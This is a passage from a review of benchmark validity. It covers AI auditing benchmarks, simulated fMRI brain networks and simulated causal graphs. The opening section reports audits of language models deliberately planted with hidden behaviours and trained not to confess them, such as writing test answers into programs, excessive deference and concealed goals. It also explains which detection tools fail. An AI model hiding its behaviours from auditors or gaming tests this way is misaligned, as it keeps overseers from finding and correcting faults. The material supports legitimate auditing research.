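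Scaffolded text completion has a high average because of its results on the models planted with documents. It succeeded in 86.6% of audits of these models after fine-tuning against confession and 82.6% after KTO. Its overall rate was 58.0%, so its average on the models planted with conversations must have been about 31%. The tool probably did better on the models planted with documents because continuing raw text closely resembles how they learned their behaviours.

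A reward model doesn't write text, so these three sampling methods would not work on one. Scaffolding would still be useful, because another model could write 100 varied counterfactual pairs and score them all in one call.

The white-box tools were honesty steering, steering towards confession, sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Their average effect depended on how the authors had trained the audited model:

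| Planted with | Trained against confession with | Average change from white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Fine-tuning | +6.7 points (from 40.2% to 46.9%) |
| Conversations | Fine-tuning | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | KTO | −3.8 points |

Activation oracles and steering towards confession helped most. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders added little for any of the four types, although they sometimes helped with a particular behaviour. When documents were used to plant opposition to AI regulation in a model, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 audits by chatting, 8 of 16 with the autoencoder and 14 of 16 with the oracle.

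Those regulation results may be too favourable, because the tools were adjusted on 12 of the 56 models, including this one. All 12 had been fine-tuned not to confess, which might also explain some of the difference between the rows of the table.

An error in the KTO data also affected the first version of the benchmark. On average, 11.2% of the training examples had a user's message where the model's reply should have been, and the models learned to invent replies from the user. The authors found the error by searching the audit transcripts for behaviours they hadn't planted. They then retrained the models and repeated the experiments. This report gives the corrected success rates.

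### Why good evidence did not lead to correct answers

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an investigation. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 read a tool's outputs on fixed prompts and made ten guesses. In another, a stronger model that knew the planted behaviour judged whether each output pointed towards it. Tools that did well in these tests did not always improve the full audits. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest three reasons for it.

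Agents often underused their tools. In two-thirds of the audits where unscaffolded text completion was available, they never tried it. In models whose behaviours were planted with documents, agents with the unscaffolded version succeeded only about 15% of the time on behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably revealed. When agents used prefilling, they often chose openings that the model would probably have written anyway.

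Some tools distracted agents from better lines of inquiry. Agents who read Petri's summaries questioned the model roughly a third as often as agents who could only chat. The agents with summaries found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 for chat alone, but found a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60. Honesty steering often made models claim faults they didn't have, and the agents investigated those instead of the real ones.

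Agents also failed to work out what the evidence meant. For the model that put test answers into its programs, the autoencoder returned features about the input and output formats of programming competitions. This was a good clue, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. Agents misread evidence from black-box tools too. Petri's summaries accurately described a model that became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and agents mistook this for flattery.

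Claude Haiku 4.5 is a relatively small model, and the authors expect the gap to narrow as agents improve. Scaffolding raised success rates by doing some of the agent's work, which is evidence for this.

### How planting affects the difficulty of an audit

Averaged over the tools, audits succeeded 51.3% of the time on models whose behaviours were planted with documents and that were fine-tuned not to confess them, but only 22.2% of the time on models whose behaviours were planted with conversations and that were trained with KTO. The planting method may not explain all of this difference, because *AuditBench* did not match the models on how strongly they showed their behaviours.

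Szablewski and colleagues did match this, and still found large differences. They also trained clean models on the replies of planted ones, so that the clean models picked up the habit without seeing the original training data. Activation oracles identified the habit in 41.1% of tests on the directly trained models and 16.3% on these copies. The rate was only 5.6% for copies of models that had learned the habit through DPO. One possible reason is that the original training texts have an unnatural style, which leaves traces in the activations of models trained on them.

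Mixing unrelated text into the training data, which should make a planted habit more realistic, had no consistent effect on the oracles' accuracy. In eight comparisons, accuracy rose twice, fell twice and stayed about the same four times. Training on the same data in a different order made little difference for the one habit tested. The choice of method therefore seems to matter more than chance variation between training runs, at least in these small models of about a billion parameters.

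Audit success also depends on which behaviour is planted. Wang, Bau and Wallace audited 163 language models with planted medical biases, such as choosing low doses for Asian patients. Their agent scored highest on biases about race and lowest on biases about age. All three white-box tools helped with race, but honesty steering lowered the score for age by 0.21 points on a five-point scale. Black-box success correlated strongly (0.79) with how often a model mentioned the bias in its step-by-step reasoning, which reward models do not produce.

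### Comparing audits with tests of single tools

In the full audits, as in *Pando*, the logit lens and ready-made sparse autoencoders added little. Szablewski and colleagues also got little valid signal from autoencoders. The teams in the original auditing game had more success with them, but their autoencoders had been trained on text that included the planted documents. The teams could also look up the training examples that activated each feature, while the agents in *AuditBench* saw only labels written for the original Llama model.

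The more favourable results for activation oracles are harder to reconcile with those of Karvonen and colleagues, who tested explanations of behaviours that nobody had planted. An agent read a conversation and predicted whether a given edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. Activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders all failed to improve its predictions. The result was the same with three families of predictor, including Claude Opus 4.8, which is much stronger than the *AuditBench* agent, so weak agents are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also concludes that such tools don't yet give agents clear gains, but it cites this study, so it is not independent evidence.

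Differences between the two tasks could explain the results. In *AuditBench*, the agent starts without knowing the behaviour, so a tool can help by suggesting a topic, which the agent can then explore in conversation. Karvonen and colleagues tell the predictor the behaviour and the proposed cause, and ask only whether the cause affects the behaviour. Their predictor can't run experiments, because the right edit would reveal the answer. Planted behaviours may also be easier to read from activations than natural ones, since narrow training can leave traces even on unrelated text.

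The ranking of tools in *AuditBench* is out of date. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains language models to report behaviours they have learned, and it outperformed all the black-box and white-box tools on the benchmark. The method has no direct equivalent for reward models, which can't describe their own preferences. Gradients and relevance patching, the most useful white-box tools in *Pando*, were not among the 13 configurations, so it is unknown whether they would keep their advantage in a full audit, where the agent can choose its own inputs.

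## What simulated brain networks taught fMRI researchers

The conflicting results for activation oracles suggest that a tool's ranking can depend on how researchers test it. Neuroscientists had the same problem more than a decade earlier, when they used simulated brain networks to compare methods for finding connections between brain regions.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood flow and oxygen, which lag neural activity by 3 to 6 seconds. Researchers divide the brain into regions, average the signal within each one, and look for relationships between the resulting series of measurements. Cao, Sandstede and Luo (2019), in *A Functional Data Method for Causal Dynamic Network Modeling of Task-Related fMRI*, distinguish two kinds of relationship. Functional connectivity means that two regions' signals are statistically related, for example because they rise and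 fall together. Effective connectivity means that one region influences the other, so it has a direction.

Nobody knows the true network in a human brain. Stimulating one region and recording the others would show which ones it influences, but experimenters can rarely do this in people. Marrelec (2009) therefore used simulated data, where the experimenter chooses the network, and simulation became the main way to test methods for inferring brain networks from fMRI data.

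### Why the blood signal hides direction

Lag-based methods use timing to infer the direction of influence between brain regions. One of them, Granger causality, comes from economics and tests whether the past activity of region A improves a prediction of region B that already uses B's own past. These methods work poorly with fMRI because the scans are too slow. A signal takes tens of milliseconds to travel between regions, but a scanner usually needs a second or more for each image, so the cause and the effect tend to fall within the same image.

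Faster scanning would not fully solve this, because blood responds more quickly in some regions than in others. Suppose region A drives region B with a delay of 50 milliseconds. Suppose also that the lag between neural activity and blood response varies independently in each region, following a bell curve with the same average and a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds. The difference between the two lags has a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.71 seconds. B's blood response will then come before A's about 47% of the time, so the order of the responses is almost useless for telling which region drives the other.

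### The 2011 simulations

Stephen Smith and colleagues used these two values, 50 milliseconds and 0.5 seconds, in *Network modelling methods for FMRI* (2011). Their NetSim data consist of 28 simulations, each with 50 simulated subjects and networks of 5 to 50 regions. A standard scan lasts 10 minutes with one image every 3 seconds, which gives 200 measurements per region.

The simulator has three levels, which Xu, Spreng and Doerschuk (2017), in *Initial Validation for the Estimation of Resting-State fMRI Effective Connectivity*, describe. The first produces neural activity from the equation

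dz/dt = σAz + Cu,

where z is the activity of every region, A is the planted network, u is outside input and C determines which regions receive it. The constant σ sets the delay of about 50 milliseconds. The second level converts each region's neural activity into a blood signal, using a model of how blood vessels swell and drain. The third adds measurement noise, set at 1% in the four most typical simulations.

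*Estimating feedforward and feedback effective connections from fMRI time series* (Sanchez-Romero, Ramsey and colleagues, 2019) gives the other standard settings. Connection strengths average 0.5 and range from 0.3 to 0.7. Each region has its own input, which switches on and off at random, staying on for 2.5 seconds and off for 10 seconds on average.

Smith and colleagues compared methods ranging from simple correlation between two regions to models of the whole network. Partial correlation, a regularised version of it, and several Bayes net methods, which search for a network of dependencies that fits the data, were among the best at finding connections. Lag-based methods did very poorly, and Xu and colleagues say Granger causality did no better than chance at identifying direction. Methods that use finer details of the signals' distributions were less sensitive to connections.

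Patel's tau did relatively well at finding the direction of connections. The FMRIB Analysis Group's *NetSim* page calls it "reasonably successful", but Sanchez-Romero and colleagues concluded from the same study that none of the methods tested was useful for this. The two judgements differ mainly in how far above chance a method must perform before anyone should rely on it.

The comparison left out dynamic causal modelling (DCM), a widely used method that fits equations for neural activity and the resulting blood response to the data. Users of DCM normally propose a few candidate networks and compare how well each fits. Trying every network is impractical, because even five regions have 20 possible directed connections and so more than a million possible networks. Smith and colleagues did, however, build their simulator from DCM's equations.

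### How partial correlation finds connections

Suppose that A drives B and B drives C, with no direct connection between A and C. If the correlation is 0.8 between A and B and 0.8 between B and C, it will be 0.64 between A and C. Simple correlation therefore suggests a connection that doesn't exist. Partial correlation removes what B can explain:

r(A,C given B) = [r(A,C) − r(A,B) × r(B,C)] / √[(1 − r(A,B)²)(1 − r(B,C)²)].

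The numerator is 0.64 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0, so the false connection disappears. In a larger network, the method controls for all the other regions when it compares each pair. Researchers can calculate every partial correlation at once by inverting the covariance matrix, reversing the signs and rescaling. The regularised version adds a penalty that pushes weak connections towards zero. In the example code on the NetSim page, a comment describes the size of this penalty as an "arbitrary choice".

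Partial correlation can also create false connections. Suppose that A and C are unrelated but both drive B, and that each has a correlation of 0.6 with B. The partial correlation between A and C, controlling for B, is then (0 − 0.36) / 0.64, or about −0.56. Once B's activity is known, high activity in A makes high activity in C less likely, because A alone can account for B. For this reason, Sanchez-Romero and colleagues argue against using partial correlation for causal questions at all. Partial correlation did well in NetSim partly because the networks had few connections, which leaves fewer opportunities for this error.

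Researchers also have to decide how large a partial correlation must be to count as a connection. One solution is to shuffle the subjects, so that A's signal comes from one person and B's from another. Two people's brains aren't connected, so the shuffled values show how large a partial correlation can be by chance.

### How Patel's tau chooses a direction

Patel's tau starts from pairs of regions that another measure has already identified as connected. It treats each region as active or inactive in each image and compares two probabilities:

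τ = P(B active, given that A is active) − P(A active, given that B is active).

*Increasing robustness of pairwise methods for effective connectivity in magnetic resonance imaging* (Bielczyk, Llera and colleagues, 2019) describes this simple form. The reasoning is that if A drives B, B should become active whenever A does, but may also become active for other reasons. Suppose that, in 200 images, A is active in 40, B in 60 and both in 30. B is active in 30/40 = 0.75 of the images where A is active, and A is active in 30/60 = 0.5 of the images where B is active. The difference, τ, is 0.25, which under this method indicates that A drives B.

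Both fractions have the same numerator, 30, so the sign of τ depends only on which region is active more often, and the method always labels the less active one as the driver. This can be wrong. Suppose A drives B and is active in 60 images, but B responds in only 30 of them and is active on its own in another 10. The probabilities are now 30/60 = 0.5 and 30/40 = 0.75, so the method labels B as the driver.

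NetSim's design makes this error less likely. Each region's own input is on for 2.5 seconds out of every 12.5, or 20% of the time. If a region also becomes active whenever its driver's input is on, it will be active 1 − 0.8², or 36%, of the time. The driven region is then more active than its driver because the simulator gives every region similar input, which probably explains part of the method's success. Causal discovery researchers later found that the variance of simulated variables could similarly reveal causal direction.

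In a real brain, regions may not receive equally strong inputs. Bielczyk and colleagues simulated two regions with inputs of different strengths. Patel's tau tolerated moderate differences, but its accuracy fell to chance when one signal was more than about three times as strong as the other. Accuracy also dropped towards 50% as noise in the driving region increased.

### The damage from badly drawn regions

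Before using any of these methods, researchers have to choose brain regions, and they often take them from an anatomical atlas whose boundaries may not match the areas that actually work together. In the most striking result of the 2011 study, Smith and colleagues simulated inaccurate regions and found that they did extreme damage to the estimated networks. They advised great caution about any result that relies on such regions.

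For example, suppose regions A and C are unrelated and their signals vary equally, but A's boundary is wrong, so its measured signal is 80% A and 20% C. The correlation between that measured signal and C is 0.2 / √(0.8² + 0.2²), or about 0.24. Partial correlation can't remove this false connection by controlling for other regions, because C's own signal is mixed into A's measured signal.

Sanchez-Romero and colleagues accounted for this problem when they analysed scans of the hippocampus and nearby areas. They combined three neighbouring parts of the hippocampus into one region because the boundaries between them are hard to draw. This reduces mixing but loses any information about connections among the three parts.

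### Simulator choices that may have decided the ranking

Bielczyk and colleagues question several of NetSim's settings:

| Setting in NetSim | Their objection |
|---|---|
| Background neural noise is 5% of the signal | Real regions also carry activity unrelated to the experiment |
| About as many connections as regions, and almost no loops | Real brain networks have many two-way connections |
| 200 images, one every 3 seconds | The Human Connectome Project has 4,800 images, one every 0.72 seconds |
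| A fixed delay of 50 milliseconds | Delays depend on distance and on how many neurons the signal passes through |

Low noise makes connections easier to find, much as an oversized bonus makes a planted rule easier to find in a reward model. The type of noise also matters. NetSim's neural noise is equally strong at all frequencies, whereas noise in real brains is stronger at low frequencies, where the blood signal also varies.

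The objection to the fixed delay is more contentious. Bielczyk and colleagues think it may have favoured methods that ignore timing, including Patel's tau, because some brain responses take 300 milliseconds or more. Sanchez-Romero and colleagues report that Smith and colleagues chose 50 milliseconds to give lag-based methods their best realistic chance, since it is near the upper end of most delays between neurons.

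Both can be right, because signals that pass through several groups of neurons take longer than direct ones. In the earlier calculation, raising the delay from 50 to 300 milliseconds reduces the share of pairs in the wrong order from 47% to 34%. Timing would still be unreliable for any one pair, but it would be much more informative, particularly with faster scanning. NetSim is therefore good evidence against lag-based methods for short, direct delays, and weaker evidence for longer ones.

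The filter that Smith and colleagues applied to the data may also have affected the ranking. Some methods infer the direction of a connection from how a signal departs from a bell curve, for example by having a few high peaks and many low values. According to Sanchez-Romero and colleagues, the filter removed some of this information, which put those methods at a disadvantage. Some of them did better in later work.

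### Networks with feedback

Only two of the 28 simulations contained feedback loops, in which activity can travel from a region back to itself. Sanchez-Romero and colleagues used the same simulator to test methods on 18 small networks with loops. Some had two-way connections, and others had only longer loops. The simulated scanner took an image every 1.2 seconds, and the researchers joined ten scans, so each method had 5,000 measurements per region instead of 200. They adjusted each method's settings on separate data before the test.

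On these networks, Granger causality found most of the connections but mistook many one-way connections for two-way ones. Patel's tau can't detect two-way connections because its sign can indicate only one direction. Two new methods that don't use timing, FASK and Two-Step, had the best combination of precision and recall. FASK measures how the correlation between two regions changes when one of them is especially active. Two-Step first finds the connected pairs, then finds connection strengths that leave the unexplained parts of the signals as independent as possible.

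They then tested these two methods on networks modelled on the brains of macaques. Anatomists had mapped 1,615 directed connections among 91 regions by injecting tracers that travel along nerve fibres. The table gives precision and recall for directed connections:

| Network | Regions | Connections | FASK: precision, recall | Two-Step: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily thinned | 28 | 52 | 0.75, 0.79 | 0.52, 0.76 |
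| Long-range connections only | 67 | 161 | 0.95, 0.31 | 0.97, 0.85 |
| Complete | 91 | 1,615 | 0.99, 0.02 | 0.82, 0.28 |

In the complete network, FASK was almost always right about the connections it reported, but it reported only about 2% of those that existed. Weak connections may explain this more than density does. Loops can make simulated activity grow without limit, so the researchers made nearly all the connections in the complete network very weak, mostly below a tenth of NetSim's usual strength. Weak connections are hard to detect in any network. FASK's recall on the long-range network rose from 0.31 to 0.63 when it had four times as much data, which suggests weakness was a large part of the problem there.

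The complete network also has 214 pairs connected in both directions. A method that assumes connections are one-way reports only one direction per pair, so it would miss at least 214 of the 1,615 connections. Its recall couldn't exceed 87% even if it made no other mistakes.

### A test in rats with electrodes

The simulations could not show which methods work on real brains. David, Guillemain and colleagues (2008), in *Identifying Neural Drivers with Functional MRI*, had already found a case where researchers could use electrodes to find out. They studied rats bred to have absence epilepsy, whose seizures last about 20 seconds and recur about once a minute when the rats are at rest. The seizures start in a part of the cortex that processes touch, then spread to other regions.

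The researchers scanned six rats and used electrodes to record activity in the touch cortex, thalamus and striatum of five others. On average, seizure spikes peaked in the cortex 5.5 milliseconds before the thalamus and 10 milliseconds before the striatum. A separate analysis of the recordings also indicated that the cortex drove the other two regions.

When the researchers applied Granger causality directly to the fMRI signals, it wrongly identified the striatum as the driver. The blood response was unusually slow in the cortex, lasting 21 seconds by one estimate, compared with 7 in the thalamus and 8.5 in the striatum. As a result, the cortex appeared to follow regions that it was driving. The researchers then used deconvolution to estimate the neural activity behind each blood signal, and Granger causality correctly identified the cortex as the driver from these estimates. DCM, which estimates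 the blood responses as part of its model, also identified the cortex.

Wang, David, Hu and Deshpande (2017) later used the data from this experiment to test Patel's tau. Bielczyk and colleagues report that Patel's tau did no better than chance on either the raw or the deconvolved signals. Granger causality and DCM found the correct directions on the deconvolved signals when the researchers combined data from all the animals. These results nearly reverse the 2011 ranking, in which Patel's tau did relatively well and Granger causality failed.

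The rat test's great advantage over NetSim is that it used real brains, but it covers only three regions and one strong, abnormal pattern of activity. The electrodes showed a clear direction for only two links, from the cortex to each of the other regions, and guessing would get both directions right a quarter of the time. In the 2008 analysis, Granger causality on deconvolved data also reported a link from the striatum to the thalamus, where the electrodes showed no consistent direction. DCM's results are more convincing because they were similar in most of the rats.

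The experiment also differed from ordinary human fMRI in that the researchers injected a contrast agent and measured blood volume instead of the oxygen signal. They chose the three regions partly because blood responses differed among them, which made the test especially hard for lag-based methods applied to raw data.

The slow spread of the seizures favoured lag-based methods once deconvolution had removed the differences in blood response. Individual spikes crossed between regions in milliseconds, but a seizure took about 1.5 seconds to spread from the cortex, 30 times the delay in NetSim. With NetSim's variation in blood delays, a lag of 1.5 seconds would appear in the wrong order only about 2% of the time. The two tests therefore contradict each other less directly than their rankings suggest. Lag-based methods did well on the seizures, where the lag was long and deconvolution had corrected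 for the blood response, and badly in NetSim, where the lag was short and the analysis used the raw signal.

### Why researchers kept using simulations

Despite their criticisms, Bielczyk and colleagues defend simulation as the usual first step in validating a method. They point out that when the true network is unknown, researchers can test only a method's reliability, or whether it gives the same answer again. Reliability isn't enough, since Granger causality on the rats' raw signals gave a statistically significant but wrong result for the group. A simulation can at least expose a method that fails under favourable conditions, and it lets researchers change one condition at a time, which they can't do with a living brain.

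Smith presented the simulations at a 2011 workshop on being a "skeptical neuroimager", in a talk called *Don't fall in love with your method*. Later studies suggest that researchers should be just as careful with benchmarks, because the correct answers for NetSim are public.

Xu and colleagues proposed a method that correlates each region's signal with a prediction made from another region. They reported the highest accuracy on direction of any method in the 2011 comparison. However, they set their method to assume that all the connections were positive and ran in one direction, and they used the true networks to help set the threshold for a connection. This information was correct for the four simulations they used, but researchers would not have it for a real brain.

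Bielczyk and colleagues' new method got 88.6% of directions right on average across the 28 simulations, compared with 84.5% for a leading earlier method. But they had chosen its settings to maximise that average, so the result overstates how well the method would do on new data. Their separate two-region simulations are better evidence that it copes with noise and uneven inputs.

Researchers were still using NetSim as a benchmark in late 2026. In *Learning Networked Dynamical Systems via Neural ODE-Based Graph Structure Inference*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a neural network that learns the connections by predicting how activity will change. They left out one simulation because its network differed between subjects. On the other 27, the average AUROC was 0.96 and the average AUPRC was 0.90. AUROC is the probability that a real connection gets a higher score than an absent one.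 AUPRC summarises precision at every level of recall, so it falls when false connections rank above real ones.

AUROC and AUPRC can differ greatly in a large, sparse network. Fifty regions have 2,450 possible directed connections. If about 50 of these are real, one per region, a threshold that wrongly accepts 5% of the absent connections will produce about 120 false ones, more than twice the number of real ones. In the simulation with 50 regions, an older method called SCOTCH had an AUROC of 0.94 but an AUPRC of only 0.34. The new method had an AUROC of 0.97 and an AUPRC of 0.79.

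Sun and colleagues drew on the principle behind Granger causality, which did very badly in Smith and colleagues' 2011 tests. Their success shows that prediction over time can recover NetSim's networks, but not that the 2011 results were wrong. The new method is much more flexible, and it learns one network from recordings with the same connections, whereas Smith and colleagues estimated a network for each simulated subject from 200 measurements per region.

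## What simulated graphs taught causal discovery

Inferring a brain network from fMRI is one case of causal discovery, the task of working out from data which variables influence which. The answer is usually a directed acyclic graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. For example, an algorithm might take 853 sets of measurements of 11 proteins and try to draw the network through which the proteins act on each other.

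Data alone often can't determine which way the arrows point. In the chain that illustrated partial correlation, from A through B to C, A and C are unrelated once B is known. The same is true of the reverse chain, from C through B to A. Graphs that imply the same independencies belong to the same Markov equivalence class, and an algorithm needs further assumptions to choose between them. *Assumption violations in causal discovery and the robustness of score matching* (Montagna, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual ones, such as no hidden common causes, no measurement errors and only certain kinds of noise. Many of these are hard or impossible to check on real data.

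Few real systems have a known causal graph, so researchers mostly score algorithms on simulated ones. A typical simulator draws a random graph, gives each arrow a random weight, and computes each variable as the weighted sum of its direct causes plus noise. One common score, structural Hamming distance, is the number of arrows someone would have to add, remove or reverse to correct the algorithm's graph. Another, structural intervention distance, is the number of pairs of variables for which that graph would give a wrong estimate of how changing one affects the other.

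Some algorithms, including NOTEARS (2018) and its successor GOLEM, came surprisingly close to the true graphs on these tests, even though the theory behind NOTEARS guaranteed only the equivalence class. In *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) found a likely explanation in the simulated data, where effects nearly always had higher variance than their causes.

### How a change of units reverses an arrow

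Suppose B = A + noise, where A and the noise are independent and each has a variance of 1. Their variances add, so B has a variance of 2. A rule that always draws the arrow from the lower-variance variable to the higher-variance one would correctly draw it from A to B.

The NOTEARS score has an effect similar to sorting variables by variance. NOTEARS predicts each variable from its proposed causes and adds up the average squared errors, so a variable with no proposed cause contributes its whole variance.

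| Scale of the data | Error if A → B | Error if B → A | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 | A → B |
| A in units 100 times smaller | 10,000 + 1 = 10,001 | 2 + 5,000 = 5,002 | B → A |
| Both variables standardised | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | Neither |

If A is a length, recording it in centimetres instead of metres multiplies every value by 100 and the variance by 10,000. The causes are the same, but the wrong direction now gets the better score. Standardising divides each variable by its standard deviation, so every variance is 1 and both graphs get the same score.

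Measuring both variables in the same units doesn't solve the problem. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald give the example of a darts player whose distance from the board affects how far the dart lands from its target. Both distances are in centimetres, but the effect may well vary less than the cause.

### Varsortability in common benchmarks

The authors introduced varsortability to measure how well variance reveals causal order:

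varsortability = (directed paths that end at a variable with a higher variance than their start) / (all directed paths).

A tie counts as half, and several paths of the same length between two variables count once. A value of 1 means sorting the variables by variance gives a correct causal order, 0.5 is what guessing would give, and 0 means the order is exactly backwards.

In a chain of four variables, where each equals 1.25 times the previous one plus noise with a variance of 1, the variances are 1.0, 2.6, 5.0 and 8.8. The chain has six directed paths (three of one step, two of two steps and one of three). Each path ends at a variable with a higher variance than the one it starts from, so varsortability is 1.

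Random weights usually produce the same pattern. In the 2021 simulations, the weights were between 0.5 and 2 in size and could be positive or negative, so two-thirds of them were larger than 1 in size. A weight that large is enough to make an effect vary more than its cause if nothing else connects the two, and noise and other causes add more variance. If the cause has no causes of its own, the probability that the effect varies more rises above 93%. Varsortability averaged more than 0.94 in all the linear simulations and more than 0.71 in commonly used nonlinear ones.

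A similar build-up along the arrows probably helped Patel's tau on the simulated brain networks.

### Sort-and-regress

To find out how far variance alone could get, the authors wrote a deliberately simple algorithm, *sortnregress*. It has two steps:

1. Sort the variables from lowest to highest variance.
2. Regress each variable on all the earlier ones, with a penalty that sets weak coefficients to zero, and draw an arrow for each coefficient that remains.

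They compared sort-and-regress with other algorithms on random graphs of 10, 30 and 50 variables, with 1,000 observations from each graph. On the raw data, it matched NOTEARS and GOLEM. They then standardised the same data and reran the comparison. NOTEARS did far worse, as did the version of GOLEM that assumes equal noise in every variable. Sort-and-regress could now only regress the variables in a random order.

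The drop after standardising is stronger evidence that NOTEARS depended on scale than the match on raw data. The match shows that the benchmark was easy, but NOTEARS might have solved it another way. Standardising changes the scale but leaves the graph and all the correlations the same, so an algorithm that fails afterwards must have depended on the scale. A second version of GOLEM, which allows unequal noise, improved when the data were standardised. This fits the paper's analysis of how the algorithms learn, in which this version favours arrows into low-variance variables in its early steps. The paper's claim that those steps largely determine the final graph remains a conjecture.

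The NOTEARS score is legitimate when every variable has the same amount of noise, and standardising the data breaks this assumption. But someone with real data in arbitrary units has no way to restore the right scale.

An even cruder method did well on nonlinear data. It sorted the variables by variance and drew an arrow from each one to every later one, without regression. On one type of sparse graph, its average structural intervention distance was 7.7, compared with 27.9 for a random order. On one type of denser graph, it was 7.6, compared with 59.5.

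On the protein data, varsortability averaged 0.57, close to guessing, and the algorithms' advantage in the simulations did not consistently reappear. The paper also cites a 2019 competition on climate data, in which ordinary regression on the raw data beat causal discovery algorithms because the size of the regression coefficients was informative.

### What standardising leaves behind

Standardising has become a common remedy. *Composable Causality* (Ferdous and Gani, 2026), for example, uses it to remove varsortability from simulated time series. But the 2021 paper had already warned that standardising doesn't remove every clue. In the four-variable chain, the correlations between neighbours rise in the causal direction, from 0.78 to 0.89 to 0.94, and standardising doesn't change them. A rule that chooses the direction in which correlations rise does better than chance, even though the chain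 and its reverse are in the same equivalence class.

Reisach, Tami and colleagues (2023), in *A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order*, turned this into a general method. They calculate R², the share of a variable's variance that a regression on all the other variables can explain. R²-sortability is then defined like varsortability, with R² in place of variance. For the four-variable chain, the figures are:

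| Variable | Variance | Variance after standardising | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 1 | 61% |
| Second | 2.6 | 1 | 85% |
| Third | 5.0 | 1 | 92% |
| Fourth | 8.8 | 1 | 89% |

R² falls only along the path from the third variable to the fourth, so R²-sortability is 5/6, or 0.83, before and after standardising. R² tends to rise along a chain because each variable gets about the same amount of new noise while its total variance grows, so noise makes up a shrinking share. The R² of the last variable provably approaches 100% as a chain gets longer if the average logarithm of the weights' absolute values is above zero. For weights spread evenly between 0.5 and 2, that average is about 0.16. After standardising, the later variables in a long chain are almost exact copies of their causes, although the benchmark was supposed to represent a noisy system.

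They simulated 1,000 systems of 20 variables and standardised the data. Sorting by R² and then regressing beat a random order whenever R²-sortability was above 0.5. When R²-sortability was close to 1, the method outperformed PC, an algorithm based on conditional independence, and matched or beat FGES, which searches for the best-scoring graph. All the weights had absolute values between 0.5 and 1, so avoiding large weights is not enough to prevent the pattern. Much smaller weights weaken it, but they also make relationships between distant variables hard to detect.

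On the protein data, R²-sortability was 0.82, but this helped little. The average structural intervention distance was 48.1 for the R² method, 43.7 for PC and 52.6 for a random order. A graph with no arrows scored 53. The algorithms differed much less than in the simulations, and none did well.

### Ordering by the shape of the graph

Both measures of sortability depend on the numbers a simulator assigns to a graph. Reisach, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *A Topological Sorting Criterion for Random Causal Directed Acyclic Graphs*, found a clue to the causal order in the graph itself. They define a variable's relatives as all the variables that share an ancestor with it, counting each variable as its own ancestor.

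If A and B both cause C, then A's relatives are A and C, B's are B and C, and C's are all three. An effect shares all its causes' ancestors, so it has at least as many relatives as each of them. In a simple chain, every variable descends from the first one, so the counts are all equal and can't show the variables' order. In random graphs with roughly one to five arrows per variable, which include many published benchmarks, the count usually rises from cause to effect.

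Relatives are correlated with each other unless their effects cancel, so the algorithm can estimate how many relatives each variable has by counting its significant correlations. It then sorts the variables by that count and regresses as before. On graphs with one or two arrows per variable, which are very commonly used, this performed almost as well as FLOP, a leading recent algorithm, in several of the simulations.

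Graph shape is less clearly a shortcut than variance is. If the number of relatives rises along every arrow, the equivalence class provably contains only the true graph, so an algorithm can legitimately work out every direction from conditional independence. FLOP, which aims only to find the equivalence class, had the best results on all but the densest graphs, probably in part because the classes were so small. It may have been doing its intended task on unusually easy graphs.

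*Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald, 2026) shows this by changing the graphs. On random graphs of 50 variables, FLOP beat DirectLiNGAM, an algorithm that infers direction from noise that doesn't follow a bell curve. On chains of 50 variables, where 50 different graphs are equivalent, FLOP found the links but had to guess their directions, and DirectLiNGAM won.

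Whether random graphs are too easy depends on the application. Reisach, Blanchard and colleagues measured sortability by relatives in several graphs from real domains. Sortability was 0.50 for the protein network, 0.86 for a medical monitoring system with 37 variables, and 0.96 for a full factory production line with 98 variables.

### Simulators built to remove the patterns

*Standardizing Structural Causal Models* (Ormaniec, Sussex and colleagues, 2024) avoids rising variance by standardising each variable as soon as it is generated, before it influences the next one. In the four-variable chain, the second variable's variance of 2.6 is scaled back to 1, so the third also starts with a variance of 2.6 instead of 5.0. Each variable after the first gets 61% of its variance from its cause, and every neighbouring correlation is 0.78, so the correlations are the same in both directions along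 the chain. The paper also proves that linear systems generated this way don't become nearly deterministic as they grow, unlike ordinary simulations standardised at the end.

*Better Simulations for Validating Causal Discovery* (2024) adapts a method for drawing random correlation matrices so that the result fits a given graph. The paper presents this as a way to avoid varsortability without introducing new settings that might cause other problems.

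The designers don't agree on what unbiased data should look like. *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation* (2025) calls varsortability "nonphysical" but argues that data from any causal system should have a mild R² pattern opposite to the usual one. If so, a simulator with an R²-sortability of exactly 0.5 would be slightly unrealistic.

Reisach, Blanchard and colleagues tested all three simulators and found that each kept varsortability near 0.5, but the standardise-as-you-go method still produced high R²-sortability in denser graphs. Sorting by relatives worked on data from all three, since changing the numbers doesn't change the graph. On moderately sparse graphs, sorting by relatives did at least as well as sorting by R².

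The paper also proposes controlling this pattern by building graphs from time series. The method starts with variables that influence each other in loops, copies every variable for each time step, and draws arrows only from one step to the next. After enough steps, nearly all the copies have the same number of relatives. The paper includes a proof for certain kinds of loops and a small numerical illustration, but no broad test of whether such graphs are more realistic.

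Kugler and colleagues find that standardising during the simulation restricts the weights to a smaller range, where some real relationships nearly cancel out. This makes the data harder for algorithms that rely on conditional independence. They write that "eliminating one artifact installs another" and conjecture that this will be true of every simulator design.

### Random graphs as a negative control

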